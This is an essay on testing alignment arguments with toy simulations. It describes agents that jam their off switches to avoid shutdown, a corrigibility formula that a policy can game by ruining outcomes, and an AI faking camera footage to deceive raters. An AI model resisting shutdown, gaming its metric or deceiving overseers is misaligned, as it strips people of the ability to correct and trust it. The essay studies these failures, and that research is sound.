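# Using executable simulations to find errors in informal alignment arguments

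## What a simulation can show about an argument

AI safety researchers often have to reason about systems more capable than any they can test. Much of this reasoning consists of informal arguments, whose steps are written in prose or in mathematics that nobody has checked line by line. Some researchers write a simulator alongside the argument, a program that computes what an agent does in a toy world. They give the world few states, actions and outcomes so that they can trace how the assumptions lead to the agent's behavior. If the agent does something the argument rules out, either the argument or the program contains an error, and somebody has to find out which.

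A simulation can show that an argument is wrong even when it sounds reasonable in prose. One example is the false claim that an agent that gains exactly as much from shutdown as from carrying on has no reason to interfere with its off switch. A program to test this needs a world with a switch, a rule for when people press it, a short list of actions the agent can take, and a shutdown reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have received. The program calculates the total reward for each action and prints the best one. If the claim were true, the agent would never spend effort on the switch. A simulated world with little more than a coin and a small mechanical arm is enough to refute it.

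### States, rewards and utility

Such programs usually use a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. A state is a complete description of the toy world at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Utility is the sum of the discounted rewards. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) defines utility the same way for a simulated agent with a stop button.

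One equation ties these together. Write V(s) for the value of state s, the most utility the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

The value of a state s is the value of the best action available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The equation is recursive because V appears on both sides. If the world ends after a fixed number of steps, one can solve it by starting at the last step, where there is no future value to add, and working backward.

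Suppose a machine runs for two steps and earns 4 in each step that it works. After the first step, its operators switch it off with probability one half, in which case it earns nothing in the second. During the first step, the machine can divert some effort to jamming the off switch, which cuts that step's earnings to 3 but guarantees a second step of work. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, working normally is worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.8, and jamming the switch is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6. A machine that maximizes expected discounted earnings therefore jams the switch, even though its reward function includes no penalty for being shut down. If the chance of shutdown falls below about 28 percent, working normally is worth more and the machine leaves the switch alone.

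### The shutdown button

This machine is a very small instance of a problem that *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes for AI systems in general. A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by the people in charge. Under the paper's full definition, it also avoids manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' power to correct it even as it builds new systems. The paper argues that, by default, an agent that maximizes utility has reasons to do the opposite, since it can usually collect more utility by continuing to run.

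The shutdown problem is a cut-down version of this. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, a first and possibly flawed attempt at stating their own goals, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two. In the model the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts once more. Soares and colleagues ask five things of the combined utility function:

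1. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent builds subagents (second agents that it constructs or sets going) and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal.

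Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of the list as the definition of corrigibility. The button in 2015 was a simplification that made a large problem small enough for proofs, not a proposal to attach literal buttons to machines.

Meeting either the second or the third requirement makes the other harder to meet, as the two-step machine shows. Suppose the machine receives a payoff c in the second step if it is off. Plain work is now worth 5.8 + 0.45c, so it beats jamming, still worth 6.6, once c exceeds about 1.8. But suppose the machine can also press its own switch, again with a penalty of 1. That option is worth 3 + 0.9c and becomes the best one once c exceeds about 6.2. Between those two values, the machine leaves the switch alone. If the penalty for tampering is only 0.1, this safe range shrinks to between about 3.8 and 4.2. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions. If an action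 that makes a press less likely is available, the agent will take it despite a penalty when the payoff for shutdown is low enough. When that payoff is high enough, the agent will likewise accept a penalty to make a press more likely.

The natural repair is to hold the payoff at the balance point whatever happens. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a technique for this called utility indifference. For every first action the agent might take, the utility function sets the payoff for shutdown equal to what the agent would expect to receive given that nobody presses the button. The prose claim about the off switch is roughly this proposal in words. The technique does much of what it should. The agent shuts down on command, and it will not give up any utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

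It fails the fourth requirement, though. An agent writing software for heavy machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command, because the adjusted payoff makes up for any utility the machinery would destroy by continuing to run. Its failure to meet the third requirement is harder to predict.

### What one run can settle

Let the normal utility be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If it watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The adjustment then raises the payoff for shutdown to 10 as well. Since 10 is more than 5, the agent builds the arm, as if arranging to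 be shut down on tails kept the coin from landing tails.

This is a counterexample, a single case that proves a general claim false. The claim covered every agent with a balanced payoff, including this one, even though nobody will ever build it. A single run is also enough to prove an existence claim if it exhibits the case, for example that a balanced payoff can coexist with tampering, or that some utility function meets a given requirement in some world.

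A simulation can prove a general claim only for the worlds it checks. For the two-step machine with c fixed at 4, the claim might be that the machine never tampers with its switch. If the cost of tampering ranges from 0.1 to 4 in steps of 0.1, and the chance of a press from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 440 worlds. A program can check them all, and if the machine leaves the switch alone each time, the claim is proved for those worlds but not for any others, such as one with a press probability of 0.25. Algebra can cover all costs and probabilities at once, because with c at 4, plain work is worth 7.6 whatever the chance of a press, and either form of tampering is worth 7.6 minus its cost. But the algebra does not cover the coin either. A researcher could check millions of worlds of this kind, grow more confident that balanced payoffs prevent tampering, and still be wrong about the next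 kind of world. Random sampling does not help much, since it measures how often failures occur in the worlds the researcher thought to sample from. And if the simulated agent is a learner, which improves by trial and error, rather than an exact planner, which searches every option, a run without tampering may only mean that the agent did not discover how to benefit from it.

Refutations have a weak point too, because a run refutes only the claim that the programmer coded. If the code departs from the prose, the prose claim is untouched. The claim's defender can also say that it was only ever about realistic systems and that no realistic system will meet such a coin. Soares and colleagues concede that the coin and arm may look innocuous. They answer that the same incentive could be disastrous elsewhere, because an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it counts as very good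 news has a reason to change those people. That seems structurally right to me, but it is a further argument that no run of the coin world provides.

### Thought experiments that run

Soares and colleagues worked out the coin and arm examples on paper, which raises the question of what a program adds to a good thought experiment. Philosophers discussed this long before anyone simulated a shutdown button, mostly in connection with artificial life, the field that builds simple lifelike systems in software and hardware. One of them, Daniel Dennett, published *Artificial Life as Philosophy* in 1994, and in *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995) he told a group of roboticists that they were doing philosophy without noticing. He observes that in a philosopher's thought experiment "the batteries never go dead". Everything behaves as the theory expects, so the result can surprise only the audience,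 whereas building a working model can also surprise the person who builds it.

Dennett also notes the temptation to tinker with a simulation until it gives the desired results. He thinks this is perfectly acceptable for people exploring what they can get to work. When testing a safety claim, whether it is acceptable depends on which result the researcher is after. Adjusting a toy world until the agent behaves well provides very little evidence that it always will. But if the researcher adjusts the world until the agent misbehaves, the result is a counterexample, however many attempts it took, provided the final world still satisfies the claim's conditions.

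Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, calls such models "computational thought experiments" and counts them as an innovation in philosophical method. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) offers a more useful term, "opaque thought experiment", for one whose consequences follow from its premises, but not obviously. If this is right, a run shows what its author's assumptions imply, but adds no information about the world beyond what the author put in. This makes it well suited to testing an argument whose conclusion is suspected not to follow. However, somebody may see the result without understanding it. On Beisbart's (2021) account, Paul Humphreys traces the opacity of simulations to computational steps that people cannot know. This is a good reason to keep toy worlds tiny, because with two steps and three actions,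 a reader can redo the whole computation by hand.

*The computational philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, 2021) gives the fullest defense of the practice. It lists six uses of thought experiments and argues that simulations can do better at all of them except eliciting moral intuitions. The other five include justifying claims about what would happen if things were different and showing that a conclusion does not follow from common assumptions. The paper's best example concerns people who try to learn a language from aliens bent on deceiving them. With two words, "true" and "false", no meaningful language emerges, as most readers would guess. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman expected a third word to make no difference, but in a model by the philosopher Elliott Wagner it produces chaos in the technical sense. The aliens deceive people for a while, people catch on, and nobody can predict when the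 advantage will shift again.

That argument rests on how badly people imagine societies of many interacting agents, so it doesn't apply to a single machine with a button. Intuition fails there for a different reason, which is that an optimizer goes through options that the person making the argument never considered. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator. One of the solutions was a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The example also shows a limit of simulation, because the circuit evolved in physical hardware. A simulator of the circuit alone would have contained no nearby computers, so the trick could not have appeared. Even a complete search covers only the actions and states that somebody wrote down.

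Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's second argument, that "you can't hide assumptions from a computer," applies to alignment more easily than their first. Kant held that if everyone broke promises when convenient, nobody would believe promises any more. To program this, one has to decide who hears about a broken promise, how long people remember it and what counts as convenient, none of which Kant specifies. The off-switch claim has a similar gap. "Exactly as much" could mean equal to what the agent expects given that nobody presses the button, or equal to what it would have earned had nobody pressed it, and a programmer has to pick one. The coin problem arises from the first reading. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of the second might fix it, but they leave the question open. Whether coding generally makes people better at spotting such gaps is an empirical question, and Mayo-Wilson and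 Zollman admit that their evidence is their own experience as modelers and teachers.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman respond to the complaint that toy models contain false assumptions by arguing that such models can still show that something is possible or that a conclusion does not follow. This defense applies to the coin world as long as the claim under attack is fully general. It does not justify using the coin world to predict what a deployed system will do. They also see no reason to think bugs are more common than ordinary fallacies, and they note that other people can find bugs in published code. They don't provide counts of either kind of error, but their point about published code is persuasive, at least for authors who publish theirs.

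### Looking for failures without code

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, looks for the same kind of error by imagining failures. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a training method that might avoid producing an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and thinking of a plausible story in which the method produces one anyway. A single story rules the method out, even if it is unlikely, because the goal is a method that works in the worst case. In that respect, the logic is the same as for the coin and the arm.

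One method has an AI predict what its cameras would show after each possible plan, asks people to rate the predicted videos, and picks the plan with the highest rating. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Under some plan, it would gain influence in ways no rater can see and use that influence to feed the cameras false footage. The false footage looks better than any real future, so the search selects that plan. A toy version with an action called "fake the video" that earns a high rating would prove almost nothing, because the programmer would have put the disputed step in by hand. The dispute is over whether such plans exist for real systems, and a detailed story is probably more useful for settling that than a small program.

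Stories can hide contradictions, though. Another of Christiano's targets, imitative generalization, searches for models of the world that people can understand. In the failure story, an AI predicted everything by simulating physics in fine detail, down to the computer holding its data. This was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. Anyone who tried to write that world as a program would likely have run into the problem early. But a repaired version of the objection required only that the AI's model be alien to people, not atomically exact, and Christiano judged it plausible enough that the method needed repair or replacement. So a flaw in a counterexample does not show that the claim it was meant to refute is true, and neither does a bug in a simulator.

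In this method, Christiano would implement a proposal only once it is precise and nobody can find a failure story, partly as a last step in making it precise. Until then, working on paper is faster and allows extreme cases that no one could run. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. Even then, he did not expect a literal proof of safety, and he thought that experiments could still turn up failures nobody had imagined.

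## Writing the claim so that a program can refute it

A program can refute a claim only if the claim rules something out. Most safety arguments do rule things out, but they tend to leave it unstated. "The agent has no reason to touch its off switch" sounds like a remark about motives, and a programmer has nothing to check until somebody rewrites it as "in no world of this kind does the highest-scoring plan include touching the switch." Four steps lead from the first sentence to the second:

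1. Find the hidden "always" or "never" in the argument.
2. Name the agent, the options open to it and what it knows when it chooses.
3. Write down the behavior that the argument predicts, before running anything.
4. Put into the toy world the outcomes that, according to the argument, the agent will not choose.

The last step, making the forbidden outcome possible in the simulation, is the easiest to skip, because an author who believes the agent will never do something has little reason to write code for it. If an exact planner's options leave out that outcome, the claim will hold in the simulation under any reward function. For example, a simulated agent that cannot build subagents will never build a disobedient one.

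Max Harms's formula for human power is a good case to practice on because it is short and because Harms's careful argument that it would make an AI obedient was wrong.

### A formula for human power

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a series of posts in June 2024 arguing that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). The overview, *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), treats obedience, transparency and willingness to be shut down as consequences of one simple property. Most of the series is informal, but one post proposes a mathematical measure of corrigibility, based on a measure of how much power the AI's principal (the person it serves) has.

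The intuition is that people have power over something when their values shape their actions and their actions shape how it turns out. Harms imagines a queen whose servants read her face and bring her favorite dish whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but her orders do nothing, so Harms wanted her power to come out as zero. An earlier attempt, which compared the person's action with doing nothing, had failed on cases like this. The formula therefore considers a person who acts on one set of values while having another:

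power(x) = E[ v(d) ] − E[ v(d′) ]

Here x is the situation, including whatever the AI has set up. The value systems v and v′ each assign a number to every possible outcome and are drawn from a fixed distribution Q that favors simple value systems. In the first term, the person acts as someone with values v would but has values v′, and the outcome d depends on both. In the second term, the person has values v′ and acts on them, which leads to outcome d′. The formula scores both outcomes by v, and E means the average over all the draws. The second term is a baseline that measures how well the world would suit v if the person's actions had nothing to do with v.

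Harms calculates the queen's power with v held fixed at her own values, which are 80 for pizza, 10 for cake and −50 for broccoli. She orders her favorite 90 percent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 percent of the time. If the servants bring the dish she ordered 70 percent of the time and each of the others 15 percent of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. The baseline is 13.3, so her power is about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to nearly 57. If they only read her face, the two terms are equal and her power is zero, as intended.

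Harms also saw that if Q were the AI's own forecast of what people value, the AI could raise its score by making people's values more random, so Harms fixed Q in advance. A reader later asked whether the AI would gain by manipulating people into always ordering pizza, if pizza were the easiest thing to provide. Harms showed that this would reduce their power to zero, because their actions would no longer depend on their values. By then the formula had passed several tests on paper, each for a kind of bad behavior that somebody had thought of.

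### The argument for obedience and the flaw in it

The argument is easier to follow with two simplifications that Harms introduced later. Suppose that people's actions reveal exactly which values they are acting on, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it likes. The AI's policy is then a function f with two inputs, the person's true values and the values that the person's action reveals, and the formula becomes:

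power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

In the first term, v is the second input, so the AI can raise its score by doing what the person asks for through their action. In the second term, both inputs are v′. The AI has no access to v there, so it cannot deliberately make things bad by the standards of v specifically. An AI that ignored the revealed values would risk doing worse on the first term. Harms concluded that even an AI that knew people's values perfectly would do best by doing what they ask for through their actions.

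This also seemed to handle the shutdown button. Even if the AI knows that the principal almost certainly wants it off, it does not shut itself down at the start, because it could then no longer respond to any other command. It helps the principal express a wish, waits for the button and then obeys. *0. CAST* called this a better solution to the shutdown-button toy problem than any Harms had seen elsewhere, but Harms also wrote that the measure was incomplete and warned against making it central to any training process.

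Harms published the flaw in November 2025. An AI that compares its two inputs can score higher than an obedient one. If the inputs differ, it does what the person's action asks for. If they match, it makes the world as terrible as it can by the standards of as many value systems as possible. In draws where v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruining the world doesn't affect the score. In all other draws, the inputs to the first term differ, so the AI obeys and that term is as high as possible. The inputs to the second term always match, so the AI ruins the world there and the formula subtracts as little as possible. Outside the formula, people's actions usually match their values, so the AI would ruin the world for the people it serves.

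The original reasoning was right that the AI cannot aim at v in the second term. But the AI doesn't need to, because an outcome that is terrible by nearly every standard is very likely terrible by v as well.

Harms found the error while working through a toy problem at a forum user's request, and does not report running a program. None of the other researchers who read the proposal seemed to have noticed it, and as far as Harms knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously vetted the mathematics. By then the error had been public for about 17 months. During that time, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) had listed training on a formal corrigibility metric as one of five possible training methods, citing the 2024 formalism for the metric. Agents would learn to score well on the metric with simulated principals, and their successful runs would become training data for language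 models. *0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

Harms came close to finding the problem in the original 2024 post, which says that an AI could raise its score by making worlds that suit one value system look terrible to all the others, and that this probably needs more thought. But the equation behind that remark assumed an AI that obeys whatever the action reveals, so it could not describe a policy that obeys in some cases and destroys in others.

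### Turning the argument into a test

Harms's conclusion is worded like a description of one AI, which "would" arrange things to satisfy the preferences people reveal, but it implicitly claims that no policy of any kind ever scores higher than obedience. Stating the claim this way makes clear that a single better policy would refute it, and that checking incompetent, perfect and face-reading servants cannot establish it.

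The agent is an exact planner that compares whole policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Its options are the outcomes it can bring about for each combination of inputs. The agent's knowledge matters at least as much as its options. Harms's argument covers an AI with perfect knowledge, so the program must let the policy depend on the person's true values as well as the revealed ones. A programmer who thinks of the AI as a machine that takes orders could easily leave out the true values.

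The prediction is that, for every combination of true and revealed values, the top-scoring policy delivers the outcome that the revealed values rank first. How to interpret a tie also has to be decided in advance. If a ruinous policy ties with obedience, the claim that the AI will obey has failed, although the weaker claim that obedience is among the best policies still holds. The test has to judge the top-scoring policy by the outcome the person gets, because whether a high power score goes with good behavior is the very thing in question.

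It is harder to decide fairly what counts as a failure after seeing the results. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops a different measure of human power, notes that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power along with it. A researcher who leaves that question open can count a run in which both gain power as either a pass or a failure.

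The last step is to list the outcomes that the agent supposedly won't choose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) names some candidates for its own measure. It suggests that an agent maximizing the measure might manipulate people's beliefs and would sometimes refuse to be paused, based on worked situations and a learning experiment in a gridworld, a toy world laid out in squares. A toy world can test for refusal to be paused only if it contains a pause command that the agent can ignore.

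For Harms's formula, the missing outcome is ruin. Adding a "fake the video" action would have rigged the test of Christiano's video-rating AI, but adding ruin by hand does not rig this one, because Harms already grants the AI enough power to bring about any outcome. The program computes whether the formula gives the AI a reason to choose ruin, which is the point in dispute.

### Eighty-one policies

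The following example is this report's own illustration. There are two equally likely value systems and three outcomes, called A, B and ruin. One value system ranks A first and the other ranks B first. Each gives its favorite 1, the other's favorite 0.2 and ruin 0. The AI sees a person's true values and revealed values, which makes four combinations, and its policy assigns one of the three outcomes to each. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 policies. Two of them matter most:

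| True favorite | Revealed favorite | Obedience | Ruin on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | ruin |
| A | B | B | B |
| B | A | A | A |
| B | B | B | ruin |

The whole test fits in a few lines of Python, with `w` standing for v′:

```python
from itertools import product

worth = {"A": {"A": 1, "B": 0.2, "ruin": 0},
         "B": {"A": 0.2, "B": 1, "ruin": 0}}
cases = list(product("AB", repeat=2))    # (true, revealed)

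def power(f):
    return sum(worth[v][f[w, v]] - worth[v][f[w, w]]
               for v in "AB" for w in "AB") / 4

policies = [dict(zip(cases, outcomes))
            for outcomes in product(["A", "B", "ruin"], repeat=4)]

for f in sorted(policies, key=power, reverse=True)[:4]:
    print(round(power(f), 2), f)
```

The scores are easy to check by hand. In half of the draws, v and v′ are the same and contribute nothing. In the other half, obedience gets 1 from the first term and loses 0.2 in the second, so it scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy that ruins on a match also gets 1 from the first term but loses nothing in the second, so it scores 0.5, the highest of all 81 policies. Two policies that ruin on only one of the two matches score 0.45, so obedience ranks fourth. A person whose actions match their values gets 1 from the obedient AI and 0 from the AI with the highest-scoring policy.

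If the programmer leaves ruin off the list, only 16 policies remain, and obedience wins with 0.4 while the runners-up score 0.2. The flawed formula passes even though the program has no bug, because the program correctly computes the scores for a world with only two outcomes. Potham and Harms proposed training agents on a formal metric in simulated worlds. If somebody had done that with this metric in worlds like this one, the agents could not have shown the flaw.

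Leaving out the AI's knowledge also hides the flaw. If ruin stays on the list but the AI sees only the revealed values, its policy has to treat a match and a mismatch alike. That leaves nine policies, and obedience again scores highest, at 0.4. Harms considered whether one could rely on that kind of ignorance and decided against it. A policy chosen on the assumption that the AI can't tell what people want is weak evidence of what happens if it can.

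The result does not depend much on the numbers. Any outcome that both value systems rate below 0.2 is enough for another policy to beat obedience. If ruin were worth 0.19 to everyone, the policy that ruins on a match would still beat obedience, 0.405 to 0.4. The list only needs to contain an outcome that both kinds of people like less than getting the other's favorite. Most real situations contain many such outcomes, so the small world probably does not exaggerate how easily the formula goes wrong. It does exaggerate the AI's control over outcomes, though Harms's own argument relies on the same assumption.

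### Trying the repairs

The obvious repair is to drop the negative term and maximize the average value of what people get when their actions express their values. This works in the small world, where obedience scores 1, the runners-up score 0.8, and ruining on a match scores only 0.5 because the ruin now lowers the AI's score.

Harms has doubts about this repair that checking the 81 policies cannot resolve. If a person's action leaves their values unclear, the repaired formula gives the AI more reason to serve typical or simple values instead. Harms's example is an AI that gathers power because power is useful under most value systems, and keeps gathering it until somebody resolves the ambiguity. In the small world, every action exactly reveals the values behind it, so this ambiguity never arises.

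A slightly different toy world shows the effect. Suppose three quarters of people prefer A and the rest prefer B. Each person values the option they prefer at 1, the other at 0.2, and nothing being done at 0.5. When a request arrives garbled, delivering A is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average and delivering B is worth 0.4, so the AI delivers A without waiting, although a quarter of the people who might have sent the request wanted B. If the AI can also ask the person to repeat the request, and asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9 and the AI asks. This fits Harms's remark that the AI would still have an incentive to give people a clear way to express their preferences. If asking lowers the value by more than 0.2, the AI delivers A without asking.

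Harms's other repair keeps the negative term but adds a third draw from Q, so that the values the AI sees in the second term are unrelated to the action:

power* = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′)) ]

The AI can no longer infer from a match between the two inputs which term it is in. Harms thought this would stop the AI from getting anything useful out of the true values. But Harms disliked the added complexity and the remaining minus sign, and did not think the formula captured what power means.

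With the three original outcomes, this version passes. Obedience scores 0.4 and wins, and ruining on a match scores 0.2. But obedience no longer wins if we add a spiteful version of A, worth 0.9 to people who prefer A and 0 to people who prefer B, and a spiteful version of B that mirrors it. The best of the 625 policies then delivers the spiteful version of whatever the person asks for and scores 0.45, while obedience still scores 0.4. The person loses a little, and everyone with the other values loses everything they had from the original outcome. This policy wins because the formula subtracts how much an outcome pleases people who didn't ask for it. The problem is close to the oddity Harms noticed in 2024. Dropping the negative term also removes this incentive, since the plain version of A is then worth 1 and the spiteful one 0.9.

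Harms recommends discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale, and being extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to reflect human values. This suggests that, for every term a formula subtracts, a tester should include in the list of outcomes whatever would make that term smallest. For the original formula, this adds ruin to the list. For the version with a third draw, it adds the spiteful outcomes, provided the tester also looks for outcomes that keep the first term high. It doesn't help find failures unrelated to subtraction, such as the garbled request.

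*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (Harms, 2026) gives formalism a limited role in developing AI with current methods but still calls it extremely valuable for pressure-testing intuitions. It adds that almost none of the more than 100 applicants to a new research fund proposed formal work. One exception, a project by Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu, received $20,000. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (Harms, 2026), they will spend eight weeks trying to turn corrigibility into a "well-defined, falsifiable object" and to prove that it leads to properties such as shutdownability. They plan to verify their proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean would catch an algebra error, but it would also accept a proof that obedience maximizes Harms's original formula when A and B are the only outcomes, because that theorem is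 true.

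## Choosing what stands in for a superhuman optimizer

The two-step machine and the 81 policies both relied on an exact planner. The arguments being tested are about AI systems that can outthink people, and it isn't obvious that a loop over 81 policies can represent such a system.

### Perfect play in a small world

Holtman argues that superintelligence is easy to simulate if it means being maximally adapted to the problem of maximizing utility in a particular universe. A simulator already contains the complete physics of its toy universe, so the agent can predict the result of any action by running a copy of the same code. Its predictions are never wrong, it has nothing to learn, and it picks the action that an exhaustive search of all possible futures would find best.

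Such a planner computes V(s) using the equation given earlier, and the amount of computation depends on the method. With four possible moves and 20 steps, there are more than a trillion sequences of moves. But many sequences lead to the same state, so a planner that stores the values it computes doesn't have to recompute them for each route. Holtman's simulator, which includes several optimizations, runs every simulation in the paper in less than two seconds on one processor core.

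An exact planner is the harshest test of a claim about incentives, because it acts on even the slightest reason to touch its off switch. It can also predict exactly how the simulated people will behave, because it plans with a copy of the simulation's rules, which include their behavior. But it can influence them only in ways the programmer has coded. In Holtman's main example, an AI that runs a car factory can lobby people about when to press its off switch, and one parameter sets how much each act of lobbying changes the timing.

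Under this definition, though, even a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is superintelligent in the universe of tic-tac-toe. People worry about advanced AI partly because it might think of something nobody else has, like the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A planner that chooses among five actions can't do that. In theory, Holtman's model allows for invention, because its set of actions contains every series of commands that the agent could send to any actuator or subagent that might exist. In a simulator, however, somebody has to write the actions down. The agent is easy to write because most of the difficulty is now in the simulated world. Holtman reports that the main difficulty was devising tests to increase confidence in the code and in the richness of the behaviors it allowed.

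So the argument holds for claims about which option an agent will choose, but not about which options it will think of. For example, an exact planner can test whether an AI would choose to jam its switch, but not whether the designers have thought of every way to jam it.

A programmer can narrow this gap by supplying small moves instead of finished plans. If "jam the switch" is a single action, the planner selects it. If the actions are step, lift, carry and drop, the planner can jam the switch only by combining them. There are about a million possible sequences of ten actions, most of which the programmer will never have considered.

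### Learners and planners in the same world

In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a world of this kind, a 5-by-7 grid with six movable blocks and a hole. The agent earns rewards by pushing blocks into the hole. The designer wants only one block in the hole, so a camera ends the run once one has gone in. Some sequence of moves earns the agent more than the designer intended, though no single move amounts to cheating.

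Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, programmed this world in JavaScript and put in it a deep Q-network, a learner whose neural network estimates from experience how much reward each move brings. According to *AI Risk Demos*, the learner took perhaps 100,000 trials to pick up the unintended strategy. It repeats what has worked and occasionally moves at random, without predicting the consequences of its moves, so it has to stumble on a strategy repeatedly before its estimates change much. If a strategy takes eight particular moves in a row, with four options each time, random play produces it about once in 65,000 attempts.

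A planner that searches a copy of the world could find a harmful strategy before making a single move. Gwern points out that someone watching the learner could wrongly conclude that an AI would have to try such a strategy so often that somebody would notice and shut it down. The claim that watching an AI is enough to catch bad behavior therefore passes when tested with the learner and fails with the planner, although the world and the rewards are the same. The learner is the right choice if the claim is about a system that improves by trial and error under supervision. Holtman, whose agent is omniscient from the start, regards simulators for learners, such as the 2017 collection AI Safety Gridworlds, as largely complementary to that approach.

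*AI Risk Demos* dismisses brute force as intractable and suggests Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. But an exact planner looks feasible for Armstrong's world. The agent and up to six identical blocks can be placed on the 35 squares in only about 59 million ways, and an ordinary laptop can store a value for each.

A larger search can overturn the result of a smaller one. Gwern suggests that a planner might usually find good strategies with 1,000 samples and usually find the bad one with 10,000, though these figures are illustrative. A better model of the world could have the same effect. Suppose the world contains a simulated human who can stop the agent, but the planner's model leaves out what the human does. Interfering with the human has no benefit in that model, so the planner appears safe until somebody gives it a more accurate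 one.

### Agents with imperfect models

An omniscient planner has no errors in its model of the world, so a simulation that uses one can't show the failures those errors cause. Holtman notes that a powerful agent with an imperfect model has an unsafe incentive to exploit the model's weak parts, where errors make actions look better than they are, unless it marks down actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, each really worth 5, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will appear to be worth about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 actions, that rises to almost 8.9, so a more thorough search produces a larger overestimate.

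The easiest way to bring such errors into a simulation is to keep two copies of the world's rules, an accurate copy that determines what happens and an altered copy that the agent uses to plan. The two-step machine jams its switch when the chance of shutdown is 50 percent. If its altered copy puts the chance at 20 percent instead, it values working normally at 6.88 and jamming at 6.6, so it leaves the switch alone. The error makes the machine safer, and correcting it would bring the tampering back. With this method, the programmer still has to decide which errors the agent makes.

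AIXI, the ideal agent in a theory by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, begins with uncertainty about nearly everything. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation e, it updates the weight w of each environment ν:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(e) / ξ(e)

Here ν(e) is the probability of the observation under environment ν, and ξ(e) is the weighted average of those probabilities over all environments. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, again averaged over all environments. No computer can run AIXI, but Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built small approximations and tested them in mazes.

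Most of the experiments used a 10-by-10 maze with a dispenser that gave a reward 75 percent of the time when the agent stood on it. In the simplest version, the agent knew the layout but not the dispenser's location, which left 100 hypotheses, one for each tile. If the agent stood on a tile for one step and got no reward, the weight of the hypothesis that the dispenser was there fell from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent. Listing every possible layout was infeasible, since even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion. For agents that were also unsure of the layout, Aslanides and colleagues used a model that tracked each tile separately, which needed less computation.

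Planning also took a lot of computation. For each move, the agent sampled 600 possible futures, each six steps long. In the worst case, planning time grows with the product of the number of samples, steps, hypotheses and actions, which is 1.8 million for a single move. Yet 600 samples can't cover all 15,625 possible sequences of six moves. At the discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps account for only about 6 percent of the value of a steady stream of rewards. Aslanides and colleagues describe the resulting agents as short-sighted. Thompson sampling, a method that picks one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, has a theoretical guarantee of long-run performance that AIXI lacks. It still did worse in the maze, partly because it could make no useful plan when the hypothesis it had picked placed the dispenser more than six steps away.

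A simulated agent that plans only six steps ahead may leave its off switch alone because tampering wouldn't benefit it until the seventh step. Its behavior is therefore poor evidence that a powerful AI would behave well.

They are better suited to claims about curiosity, such as that an agent that seeks out surprising observations will explore its world. Aslanides and colleagues tested two agents whose utility came from observations they had considered unlikely. Both stayed at a dispenser that gave out rewards at random, because it was the only source of surprise left. Another agent, whose utility came from reducing its uncertainty, moved on because it had nothing more to learn from the dispenser. A planner that knows its world from the start could not have tested this claim, because the claim is about exploring an unknown world. The code is public, and the accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017),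 contains further experiments.

### Programs that read each other's code

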